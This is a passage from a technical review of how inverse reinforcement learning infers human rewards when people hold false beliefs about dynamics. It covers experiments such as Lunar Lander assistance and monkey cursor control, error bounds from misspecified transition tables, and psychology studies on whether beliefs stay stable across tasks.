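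Nine men and three women took part, with an average age of 24. Each had 9 to 18 practice rounds, then played 45 rounds without assistance and 45 with it. The order varied between participants so that improvement with practice would not favour one condition.

The researchers could simulate the game's physics but had no formula for it, so they drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed. They represented the belief as a probability distribution over these settings. Game speed mattered much more than the other six parameters. Under the fitted belief, the game ran slower than it really did, which matches the observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed.

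With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001), with F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes. The spacecraft moved 30 percent more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84. The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
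|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

The low score for improvement without assistance somewhat supports the premise that players did not learn the dynamics during the experiment, but the score is self-reported.

Reddy and colleagues trained each participant's model on the pooled unassisted play of all earlier participants, because some participants played with assistance first and had no unassisted play on record yet. The study thus assumes that different people share one belief, and that this belief is the same across the nine landing sites. The researchers later fitted a model to each participant's own play and report that it was the same as the pooled one. This check is coarse, because the estimate was limited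 to 100 possible settings and depended mostly on game speed. Players with different ideas about engine power could have ended up with the same estimate.

The improvement in landings is not strong evidence that the players had this false belief. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower, and an assistant that slows the spacecraft would help them too. The study did not compare its assistant with one that simply slows the game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much effort. Under the definition used here, the simplified version counts as the believed dynamics because the person plans with it.

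The study also did not infer unknown rewards from human play, since the assistant only estimated the next state the player wanted. One reviewer suggested adding a second objective, such as hovering, to test reward inference with people. Another doubted that reward inference would be useful in practice, because it requires a person who is willing to demonstrate several tasks and is seriously wrong about the dynamics. Reddy and colleagues published their code on GitHub with a warning that some notebook cells are out of order, so repeating the experiments takes some investigation.

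### Monkeys steering a cursor

An earlier animal study, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015), used much richer actions than button presses. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to 16 targets through a brain-machine interface, a device that converts neural activity into movement. The device recorded tens of neurons in the motor cortex. At each step, it calculated the cursor's position and velocity from their previous values and the recorded activity, using a linear equation that the researchers had chosen, so the real dynamics were completely known.

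They modeled the monkey's belief as an equation of the same form with different coefficients, and assumed that the monkey uses one such equation for all 16 targets. One monkey responded to what it saw after a delay of 100 milliseconds and the other after 133, so the researchers also assumed that the monkey predicts the cursor's present position from the delayed image and its own recent commands, then aims straight at the target. This is the shared-belief assumption with known goals, although the choice rule is straight aiming instead of soft-optimal planning.

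They tested each fitted model on trials they had not used for fitting. When they interpreted the neural commands through the fitted belief, the commands missed the target by an average angle about 65 percent smaller than the cursor's actual error (70 percent for one monkey and 59 percent for the other). The monkeys were still good at the task, with success rates near 100 percent and average movement times below one second. Their errors were mostly small detours that would have been straight movements if the device had worked according to the fitted belief.

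Several checks supported this interpretation. In a simulation where the monkey's belief was correct and its commands were noisy, the fitted belief gave larger errors than the real equation, the opposite of the experimental result. The advantage of the fitted belief disappeared when the researchers scrambled the part of the neural activity that has no effect on the cursor, and also when they fitted the belief to the cursor's velocity alone.

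The result with velocity alone suggests a problem for studies that observe only behaviour. Two patterns of neural activity can move the cursor identically even though the monkey expects them to move it differently. An analyst who records only the cursor treats both patterns as the same action and loses the evidence of that difference. In Lunar Lander, the analyst sees which of the six actions the player takes, but in many everyday tasks an analyst sees the movement and not the command behind it.

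The 65 percent figure depends on the assumption that monkeys aim straight at the target. If a monkey deliberately approached some targets along a curve, the fit could count part of that strategy as a false belief.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Rewards are not always known, so some researchers estimate the reward and the belief from the same behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) was motivated by a shortage of data. An expert's demonstrations leave much of the dynamics unobserved because they show only what happens in the states the expert visits. But the expert's avoidance of a region is evidence about what would happen there.

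The method has separate parameters for the reward, the agent's belief about the dynamics and the real dynamics. The probability of a recorded path is the product of the probabilities of its actions, which depend on the reward and the belief, and of its movements, which depend on the real dynamics. The method searches for the parameters that make the recorded paths most probable.

In their experiments, however, they assume that the expert knows the real dynamics, so the belief and the real dynamics have the same parameters. The observed movements therefore also provide information about the belief.

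The test was a simulated navigation task on a satellite image with open terrain and forest. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest, so the agent had to decide whether a short cut through the trees was worth the risk. The reward was a weighted sum of image brightness and a bonus for reaching the goal, and the dynamics had 45 unknown parameters. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods and recovered the dynamics more accurately. It also did better when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to another satellite image. The test covered only one task and an agent with true beliefs, so it shows that joint estimation can reduce the data needed but gives no evidence that it can recover a false belief. In their reward-learning test, Reddy and colleagues used a version modified to learn the agent's belief as their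 joint method.

The same ambiguity appears in larger problems. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends joint estimation to high-dimensional environments. It shows that if the analyst only tries to make the expert's actions look better than alternatives, the fit raises the rewards of those actions and changes the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to more valuable states. Without further restrictions, the analyst cannot distinguish a high reward from an overly optimistic belief.

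Joint estimation can work under strong restrictions. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an animal acts rationally according to its own model of the world, which may be false, and infer both its reward and that model. In their example, an animal in virtual reality sees a "firefly" flash briefly on the ground and has to steer to that spot and stop. It can estimate its speed from the moving ground texture but has no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its own position.

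The animal updates its estimate of where it is from moment to moment, using an internal model that stays the same from one firefly to the next. Kwon and colleagues describe the model and the reward with a short list of parameters. They first train a single neural network to perform the task well for every setting of these parameters. Then they search for the setting under which the recorded actions are most probable. Since an experimenter cannot see the animal's noisy perceptions, the search averages over 50 simulated sequences of what the animal might have perceived.

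They tested the method on a simulated agent with known parameters. With data from 500 fireflies, each with about 5 to 15 recorded steps, their estimates came close to the true values. They did not compare it with other methods because they knew of none that solved the problem for continuous states and actions. The simulated agent belonged to the same family of models that the method searches, so the test shows that the method can find the right parameters if the assumptions hold, but not whether real animals fit the family.

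### Learning a whole planner

A person's errors may come from impatience or short-sightedness as well as from false beliefs. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore assume that a person uses one planning procedure across similar tasks and try to learn the whole procedure from data. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Given a policy, the researchers can also use the network to search for the reward that would produce it.

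The maps were random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven reward squares. Unlike the tasks in this report, these tasks also differ in layout. A shared planner can represent a consistent bias, such as always expecting moves to succeed more often than they do, even though the believed dynamics differ from map to map.

One version of the method learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. The other version had no known rewards. It began with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The simulated people had various biases. The overconfident ones thought that the most likely outcome of a move was even more likely than it was, and the underconfident ones thought the opposite, so both had false beliefs about the dynamics. Others discounted the future inconsistently, so that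 a small nearby reward tempted them away from a larger one. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent collects when it plans with the inferred reward:

| Simulated person | Assuming optimal choice | Assuming noisily rational choice | Planner learned with known rewards | Planner learned without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
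| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Inconsistent discounting, naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

Learning the planner worked better on average, mostly because it helped with people who discounted inconsistently and did not require knowing in advance whether a person was noisy. For the four types of people with false beliefs about the dynamics, the planner learned from known rewards never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. The network has to learn to plan from examples, so its own errors can hide the effect of a modest error in the believed probabilities.

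Shah and colleagues measured how much reward is lost by learning a planner instead of assuming an exact one. When they inferred the rewards of an optimal person with an exact model of planning, they obtained 98.1 percent of the maximum reward. The learned planners reached 86.9 percent with known rewards and 86.2 percent without them (88.5 percent in the appendix). Inverse soft Q-learning does not have to learn how to plan, because the Bellman equation is part of the method, but the only bias it can represent is a false belief.

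The version without known rewards also depended heavily on its starting point. Unless the researchers first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 percent of the maximum. Without this step, the method runs into the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Mapping behaviour directly to rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses no model of the person. It trains a neural network on behaviour paired with known rewards. One part of the network summarises a set of recorded trajectories, and another predicts the reward of any given state from that summary. The behaviour does not have to be an attempt to reach the goal, so the network can also learn from gestures. The method came close to the best possible performance in the benchmark of Shah and colleagues. It also worked beyond their table-based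 environments, in simulated tasks where a robot arm reaches for a point or picks up and places an object.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it receives. The proof assumes that people's behaviour follows the same distribution in training and in later use. This is a weaker assumption than a shared belief, because people may hold many different beliefs as long as the mixture stays the same.

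This flexibility is a disadvantage when behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose half of the people in the training data want room 1 and understand the buttons, while the other half want room 2 and have the buttons mixed up. Both groups press button 1, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is a reward of 0.5 in each room. This implies that a new person has no preference, although everybody has one. An analyst who had watched the new person in one task with a known goal, and assumed that their belief stayed the same, would know which group they belonged to.

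The experiments in this section are small compared with the largest use of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. According to Rawat and Rust, that is a 2024 Google Maps study, which estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips with a model of 360 million parameters. The Lunar Lander study used 45 rounds per player to choose the dynamics belief from 100 candidates.

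## How a slightly wrong shared belief distorts the inferred rewards

In the reward-learning test by Reddy and colleagues, the simulated user held the same false belief in every task. A real person may be less consistent. Suppose an analyst has learned the table P from someone's tasks with known rewards, but the person then plans the target task with a slightly different table P'. The analyst doesn't notice and uses P.

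The person's choices follow the equation for their own belief:

log π_a = r_a + γP'_aV − V,

where r is the true reward and V is the value function the person has under P'. The analyst considers the rewards log π_a + (I − γP_a)V̂, one for each function V̂ on the states. Setting V̂ = V gives

r̂_a = r_a + γ(P'_a − P_a)V.

If the analyst assumes the transition table P when the person believes P', the error adds γ(P'_a − P_a)V to the inferred reward for action a, where V is the person's own value function. This is the discounted difference between the next-state value the person expected from the action and the value the analyst thinks they expected. Using a value estimate V̂ other than V also adds potential shaping under P, but the analyst would face that ambiguity even with the right table.

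Some errors in the shared belief do no harm. If P' belongs to the same family as P, as it does when the person thinks room 1 is more likely by the same amount after every press, the whole error in the inferred rewards is potential shaping under P. The harm depends on how the error in the belief differs between actions or between states.

### How large the error can be

Each row of P and P' sums to one, so a slip moves probability from some next states to others. The amount it moves is the total variation distance between the rows, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Moving one unit of probability changes the expected value by at most the value spread, the gap between the largest and smallest entries of V. Hence

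|error| ≤ γ × (total variation distance) × (value spread).

The error reaches this limit when the mistaken belief shifts probability from the worst state to the best. If γ = 0.95, the belief shifts five percentage points of probability, and the best and worst states differ in value by 10, the limit is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475 per step.

If the person earns 1 for every step in the right place, an error of 0.475 is almost half of that reward. It would also turn a 50–50 choice between two buttons into a 62–38 choice. Because the error can recur at every step, its discounted total can reach 0.475/0.05 = 9.5, nearly as much as the value spread.

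The spread depends on how long the person expects a good position to last. Let R be the largest difference that moving from one state to another makes to the reward of any one action. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the believed outcomes of one action taken from two different states. The smoothed maximum can't differ between two states by more than the largest difference in a Q-value, so

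spread ≤ R + γδ × spread, and therefore spread ≤ R/(1 − γδ).

The first person in the two rooms thinks the cart's position changes the probability of where it ends up by 0.4. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.5625, which equals their value spread. Raising γ towards 1 would increase the bound only to 1.67, because they think the advantage of being in room 1 soon fades.

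When positions persist, δ is 1 and the bound becomes R/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. On a seven-by-seven grid where one corner gives a reward of 1 per step, someone starting in the opposite corner needs 12 moves to reach it and misses 9.2 in discounted reward at γ = 0.95. A spread of 10 is therefore not unusual.

In such a world the error in the inferred rewards can be larger than any reward difference. Combining the two bounds shows that it can exceed R once the assumed belief is off by more than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 5.3 percentage points at γ = 0.95 and about one point at γ = 0.99. To guarantee an error below a tenth of R at γ = 0.95, the analyst would have to know the person's beliefs to within about half a point.

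### What an optimiser does with the error

Suppose the cart is now hard to move, γ is 0.95, and the person earns 1.45 for every step in room 1. The shared belief happens to be true, but the person underrates button 1 in the target task:

| Chance of ending in room 1 | Button 1, from room 1 | Button 1, from room 2 | Button 2, from room 1 | Button 2, from room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief and real dynamics | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
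| Belief in the target task | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Being in room 1 is worth 10 more to this person than being in room 2. Under the shared belief, they would prefer button 1 by 0.95 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.38. Under the belief they actually use, button 2 is better by 0.095, so they press it 52 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes the shared belief and allows any reward r(s,a) infers the correct reward for room 1, plus a dislike of button 1 worth 0.38 + 0.095 = 0.475 per press.

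The error is always that the analyst mistakes optimism about an action for liking it, and pessimism for disliking it. Here the person thought button 2 was more effective, so they seem to enjoy pressing it.

A helper that plans with the real dynamics and this reward, and chooses without noise, presses button 2 every time. The cart is then in room 1 for 30 percent of the steps, whereas always pressing button 1 would keep it there for 70 percent. The person, who still pressed button 1 nearly half the time, kept it there for 49 percent. The helper does worse than the person because it turns a weak and mistaken preference into a fixed rule.

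The damage depends on how much the actions' real effects differ. If someone repairs the cart so that each button always leads to its own room, a helper with the same reward earns 1.45 − 0.475 = 0.975 per step by keeping the cart in room 1 and 0 by keeping it in room 2. It correctly chooses room 1 because the false dislike is now small compared with the effect of the buttons.

### Free rewards and state-only rewards

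The analyst in this example had no warning that the assumed transition table was wrong. If rewards can depend on the action, then for any behaviour and any table some reward fits perfectly, so the error distorts the inferred reward without worsening the fit.

An analyst who assumes that the person cares only about rooms has less freedom in choosing rewards to fit the person's choices. Subtracting the equations for the two buttons gives γ(P_1 − P_2)V̂ = γ(P'_1 − P'_2)V. In the example, the shared table has button 1 raising the chance of room 1 by 0.04, and the person's log-odds of choosing button 1 are −0.095 in both rooms. The inferred difference in value is therefore −0.095/(0.95 × 0.04) = −2.5. The inferred reward for room 1 is −0.36 relative to room 2, so the analyst concludes that the person wants room 2.

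This also fits perfectly, since the slip was the same in both rooms. It is worse than the false dislike of a button, because a helper would still keep the cart in room 2 after the repair. The sign of the inferred reward reversed because the five-point slip was larger than the four-point effect the analyst attributed to the buttons. A two-point slip would have halved the inferred reward instead.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state can help reveal a mistaken belief that differs between rooms. Suppose the person underrates button 1 only when the cart is in room 1. They then press it 48 percent of the time in room 1 and 58 percent in room 2. The shared table gives the buttons the same effect in both rooms, so it predicts equal frequencies for any state-only reward. The best fit is 53 percent in both rooms, and about 200 presses in each would show that this is wrong. An analyst who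 let rewards also depend on the button would fit the data exactly by inferring a dislike of button 1 of 0.40 that applies only in room 1.

Only part of the error becomes misfit, and the rest distorts the inferred rewards. The compromise still implies that being in room 1 is worth 3.2 more than being in room 2, when the person's actual difference is 8.5. On the seven-by-seven grid with four moves, there are 147 equations for 48 differences in value. If the effects of a slip were scattered evenly over the equations, a least-squares fit would put about a third of their squared size into the rewards and leave two thirds as misfit.

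### Errors from the learning stage

The person's beliefs can also differ between the known-reward tasks. In that case, the analyst learns a compromise belief that the person may never have held, and uses it in every target task.

With the minimum number of tasks, the single inferred belief isn't an average of the person's beliefs in each task. Suppose there are three states, two tasks with known rewards, and an anchor action from which the analyst can learn the person's values. The values of the three states are (10, 0, 0) in the first task and (10, 1, 0) in the second. In the first task, the person thinks that another action, taken in a given state, leads to the three states with probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). In the second task, the person thinks the same action in the same state leads to them with probabilities (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

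The analyst learns from the choices that the expected value of the next state is 5 in the first task and 5.48 in the second. Only the probabilities (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) give both numbers. A two-point change in belief causes an 18-point error because the two tasks are nearly the same, and the analyst has to learn about the second state from the small difference between them.

The analyst sees no sign of a problem, because (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) is a valid distribution and reproduces the choices in both tasks. If the belief had changed by three percentage points, the third probability would have been −0.07, and the analyst would have known that something had changed. Suppose that in a target task the person values the third state at 10 and the others at 0, and still believes (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The error in that action's reward is 0.95 × 0.18 × 10 = 1.71 per step. If the analyst had learned the first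 task's belief correctly and the person's belief had then changed by two percentage points, the error would have been at most 0.19.

With more tasks than the minimum, the estimated belief is an average across tasks that gives more weight to those with higher stakes. Suppose the analyst knows the person's values and estimates the effect of button 1 in the two rooms by least squares, with equally many presses in each task. Each task is then weighted by the square of the difference in value between the rooms. If the person believes in an effect of 0.4 in a task where that difference is 1, and 0.2 in a task where it is 3, the estimate is (1 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.22. This is close to the 0.2 from the higher-stakes task because people's choices reveal more about their beliefs when they care more about the outcome.

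Consider a person who believes in an effect of 0.4 in all later tasks and presses each button as often in one room as in the other. An analyst who uses 0.22 and assumes state-only rewards will overstate how much this person cares about the rooms by a factor of 0.4/0.22, or about 1.8. The factor is the same in every such target task, so comparisons between these tasks stay correct, but the analyst can't tell whether the person wanted room 1 enough to justify a given cost.

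### Skalse and Abate: no guarantee for any error

The calculations so far follow only the reward that keeps the person's own value function, but a guarantee has to cover every reward the analyst might infer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the analyst must have exactly the right transition table to be sure of learning a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. It adds that nearly right dynamics will presumably give similar policies, but leaves that question open.

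A year later, the same two researchers gave a discouraging answer in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). They call a behavioural model ε-robust to a given mistake if every reward the model could infer from the person's actual behaviour is within a distance ε of the true one. The model must also stay within ε when there is no mistake, and the person must never behave in a way that the model rules out.

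The result depends on how the distance between two rewards is measured. Skalse and Abate reject treating the rewards as lists of numbers and taking the ordinary distance between them. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far away without changing what anyone should do, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Similarly, in the sticky cart example, if the person earned only 0.0145 per step in room 1, the state-only analyst's estimate would be wrong by just 0.018 but would still point to the wrong room.

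They use a measure called STARC instead, which compares two rewards by how they rank policies. For each reward, STARC removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking by taking the smallest equivalent version and rescaling it to length one. It then halves the distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Two rewards that rank all policies identically are at distance 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. A reward that makes all policies equally good is at distance 0.5 from every reward that doesn't. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one, where the loss is measured as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies.

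By this measure, none of the usual models, including optimal behaviour and soft-optimal choice, is ε-robust to a wrong transition table for any ε below 0.5, however small the difference between the tables. Nor are they robust to a wrong discount in any environment where actions matter, but a wrong amount of choice noise does no harm.

The proof uses rewards that depend on the state the person reaches. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid whose edges wrap around. In one version, each move works as intended. In the other, the floor is slippery, so a move to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward might give 1 for any of the three rightward directions. A second might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each of the two diagonals, with the signs reversed for leftward moves in both. On the slippery floor,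 the average reward for choosing "right" is 1 in either case, so people with these rewards behave identically. On the dry floor only straight moves happen, so right is the best move under the first reward and left is the best under the second.

This trick doesn't work with rewards of the form r(s,a), because they don't depend on the state the person reaches, but potential shaping can have the same effect. As in the two rooms, a large enough potential can mislead a helper who uses one table without changing the choices of a person who uses the other, unless the two tables belong to the same family.

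The guarantee fails because inference goes wrong for some possible reward, even if that reward is unlikely. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the rewards to a smaller set could remove the harmful cases, provided the set contains the true reward. They also prove that limiting the size of the rewards isn't enough by itself. Even if all rewards have the same length, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking, because shaping can increase the length of a reward with a very weak preference to whatever is required.

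### Hong and colleagues: when the error stays proportionate

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies what happens when an analyst estimates a few reward parameters by maximum likelihood using a slightly wrong model of the person. The paper measures the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

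Hong and colleagues' first result is also negative. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set, there is a person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The construction makes this person much more likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones, for just one value of the reward parameters. They consider such people unlikely, and a small error in a transition table would hardly produce those spikes in probability.

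Hong and colleagues' positive result needs two conditions. First, exactly one reward must fit the data best. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, its graph must curve downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. An action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises then can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. The second condition fails even in some simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is best at low and high values of the goal reward but not in between.

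Under both conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the policies. For a false belief about the dynamics, they bound that divergence by

2|A| R_max Δ/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and Δ is the largest sum of absolute differences between corresponding rows of the two tables. Δ is twice the total variation distance, so it is 0.1 for a five-point slip. The formula is proportional to the slip, but it is very loose. For the sticky cart it gives 232, and the actual divergence is 0.028.

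The sticky cart satisfies both conditions if the reward for room 1 is the only parameter and has a limited range. The constant c is about 0.001, because the buttons have so little believed effect that the choice probabilities barely respond to the reward. A proportionate error can be large when c is small, and with the actual divergence the theorem allows an error of about 7 in the reward for room 1. The real error is 1.81, from 1.45 to −0.36, which is well within the bound but still gives the analyst the wrong sign.

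Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three small grids, moves went astray 30 percent of the time, and simulated people underestimated this risk. The analyst inferred how much these people valued a distant goal compared with a safer stop on the way. In a version of Lunar Lander, the analyst inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine. In every case, the reward error grew smoothly with the divergence between the policies, and small divergences led to small errors.

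They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a network to imitate them. The analyst's model mixed this imitation with a nearly optimal pilot, and the inferred position was more accurate when the model was closer to the imitation. But mixing moves the model directly toward the true policy, which is easier than getting a person's beliefs right. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, so the analyst couldn't mistake a false belief for a liking for particular actions.

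Skalse and Abate criticise both conditions, because several rewards fit equally well in most realistic problems and Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues accept that their distance measure is limited and recommend better ones for future work.

### Viano and colleagues: lost performance in the learner's world

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study how well a learner performs when the expert demonstrated in an environment with different dynamics. For example, an autonomous car might learn from a person driving a different car. The reward depends only on the state. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state and looks for a noisy policy that matches these frequencies in its own environment.

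They compare this learner with one whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment. The difference in total discounted reward is at most

γ R_max Δ/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a small difference in dynamics keeps changing where the learner goes, and the other because rewards add up over time. For γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1 and a slip of five percentage points, the bound is 38. The values of any two policies in this setting can differ by at most 40, so the bound rules out very little.

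An example from Viano and colleagues shows where the loss comes from. One action leads to a permanent good state and the other to a permanent bad state. In the expert's world, the first action fails 5 percent of the time and leads to the bad state instead. In the learner's world, it never fails, so the learner matches the expert's record by choosing the bad action 5 percent of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, this lowers the learner's return by 1.9, far less than the bound.

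The opposite case can be impossible to solve. If the action never fails for the expert but sometimes fails for the learner, no policy can match the expert's visits. Viano and colleagues give a rank condition for checking whether a matching policy exists.

The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control with a certain probability and makes the worst available move. In the example, an opponent who intervenes 5 percent of the time accounts for the failures, so the learner no longer needs to produce them and loses nothing. In simulated grids, the ordinary method got worse as the expert's world became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed closer to the best possible performance. The robust method did slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise. The main comparison uses the best of four opponent strengths for each problem.

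Viano and colleagues suggest using their method after a step that estimates the expert's dynamics, to handle the inaccuracy that remains. This would suit a shared belief that is only approximately right, except that their expert knows the dynamics, so the states visited reflect what the expert expected. A mistaken person acts on their belief, but the real dynamics determine where those actions lead. The analyst would first have to use the person's choices to calculate which states they would have visited if the belief had been true.

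### Why the results differ

| Source | Rewards allowed | Measure of error | Effect of a slightly wrong table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error formula | Any r(s,a), keeping the person's value function | Reward per step | At most γ × slip × value spread |
| Skalse and Abate | Any, including rewards for the state reached | Ranking of all policies, regardless of scale | No guarantee |
| Hong and colleagues | A few parameters with one best fit | Squared distance between parameters | At most proportional to the policy divergence |
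| Viano and colleagues | State-only | Reward lost in the learner's environment | At most proportional to the slip |

The theorems are compatible because Skalse and Abate let the analyst pick any reward that fits, however much shaping it contains, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits. The error formula lies in between. It describes the error that the slightly wrong belief adds, and the analyst still has to deal with the shaping.

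Viano and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by having the learner use the reward in the same environment where it matched the expert's visits. Two rewards that lead to the same policy there are equally good for this purpose, and the bound does not cover a third environment.

The measures also differ when the stakes are small. If the person in the sticky example earned only 0.0145 per step in room 1, a helper that kept the cart in the wrong room would lose very little reward, and the bound of Viano and colleagues would shrink accordingly. STARC would still put the state-only analyst's reward at the maximum distance of 1, because that reward ranks the policies in reverse order.

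## Whether people carry one belief across tasks, and how to check

An error of a few percentage points in the believed dynamics can reverse an inferred preference, so it matters how stable people's beliefs are. The shared-belief assumption takes for granted that people plan with one transition table, learn nothing between tasks, and plan at the same level of detail whatever the goal. Psychologists have tested each of these assumptions.

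### One table for acting, another for drawing

In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul gave 35 students three tasks about a ball that swings on a cord and flies off when the cord is cut, and analysed the results from 32 of them. In the catching task, the computer cut the cord and the student moved a bucket to catch the ball. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed put and the student chose when to cut the cord. Afterwards the students drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum. During the computer tasks, the researchers hid the ball's flight and showed only whether it had landed in the bucket. This gave the students little to learn from, and the researchers found no evidence of learning.

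One model of the ball's flight fitted both computer tasks, catching and releasing. It combines Newton's laws, uncertainty about how far away the pendulum is, and some noise. Its predictions correlated with the students' average responses at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing, and it was the best model for 24 of the 32 students. But only 7 of the 32 drew paths roughly consistent with it. A student's catching attempts barely predicted the same student's drawings (average correlation 0.17), although four of the attempts predicted a fifth reasonably well (0.52).

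The students drew from still pictures, so they may have lacked information about speed. To test this, the researchers had 67 other students draw the path with a mouse, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Watching changed the drawings by changing how fast people thought the ball was moving, but it did not lead them to use more accurate physics. Smith and colleagues conclude that people have several systems of physical knowledge and choose among them depending on the task.

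The catching and releasing results are encouraging for the assumption of one shared dynamics belief, since the same physics explained two tasks with different actions. The drawing result is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because people don't draw paths to collect a reward, and four drawings per student are not much data. But it is a serious warning to an analyst who wants to learn a belief by asking. If the analyst establishes an anchor action by asking a person what a button does, the answer may differ from the belief the person uses when pressing it.

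The study also shows how easily an analyst with a cruder model of noise could mistake one belief for two. Students put the bucket too close to the middle when catching and often overshot it when releasing, and their errors in matched trials correlated at only 0.35. The study's model reproduced both patterns with the same physics, because uncertainty enters the two tasks at different points.

Brain recordings also support the idea of a shared belief. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in two people with tetraplegia, who judged whether a tower of blocks would fall in one task and watched videos of physical or social events in another. They trained a decoder, a program that reads the type of trial from neural activity, to separate tower judgements from colour judgements. It then separated physical from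 social videos with up to 91.7 percent accuracy, and a decoder trained on the videos reached 77.5 percent on the towers. The same population of neurons also carried information about which hand action a participant intended. This is evidence that physical judgement and action planning use the same tissue, but decoding physical reasoning does not show what the person expects to happen. The same neurons could encode different expectations in different tasks.

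### Separate memories for separate contexts

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that the brain keeps a separate memory of the dynamics for each context (such as lifting a full cup or an empty one), estimates how probable each context currently is, and averages the memories, weighted by those probabilities.

In the experiments, people reached for a target while holding a robot arm that pushed the hand to one side. After long practice against one force, participants briefly faced the opposite force, which returned their behaviour almost to where it started. The researchers then measured how hard people pushed when the arm kept their hand on a straight line. The original adaptation came back by itself for a while. In a second group, two reminders of the original force brought back a strong adaptation that lasted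 for the rest of the experiment. An older model, with one fast and one slow memory and no contexts, predicts that this adaptation would have decayed quickly. Each group had only eight people, and the context model fitted better for six of the eight in both.

What looks like learning can be a switch between existing memories, so a belief that the analyst thought the person had dropped may come back in a later session. This bears on both the assumption that people do not learn and the assumption that they hold one dynamics belief across tasks. A third experiment, with 24 people, is closer to the analyst's problem because people could tell which force to expect from the target's location. They learned to expect different dynamics for different goals, but the forces in that experiment did depend on the target, so people had a reason to learn them separately. They have less reason to do so when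 only the reward changes, and *Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* reports that people who learned to compensate for a 30-degree rotation in one context carried the learning over to another they had not trained in.

Some models explain adaptation without inferred contexts, such as the one in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*. In that model, as in the context model, internal states can change before behaviour does. Steady choices during the training tasks therefore don't prove that internal states are unchanged.

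### A different simplification for each goal

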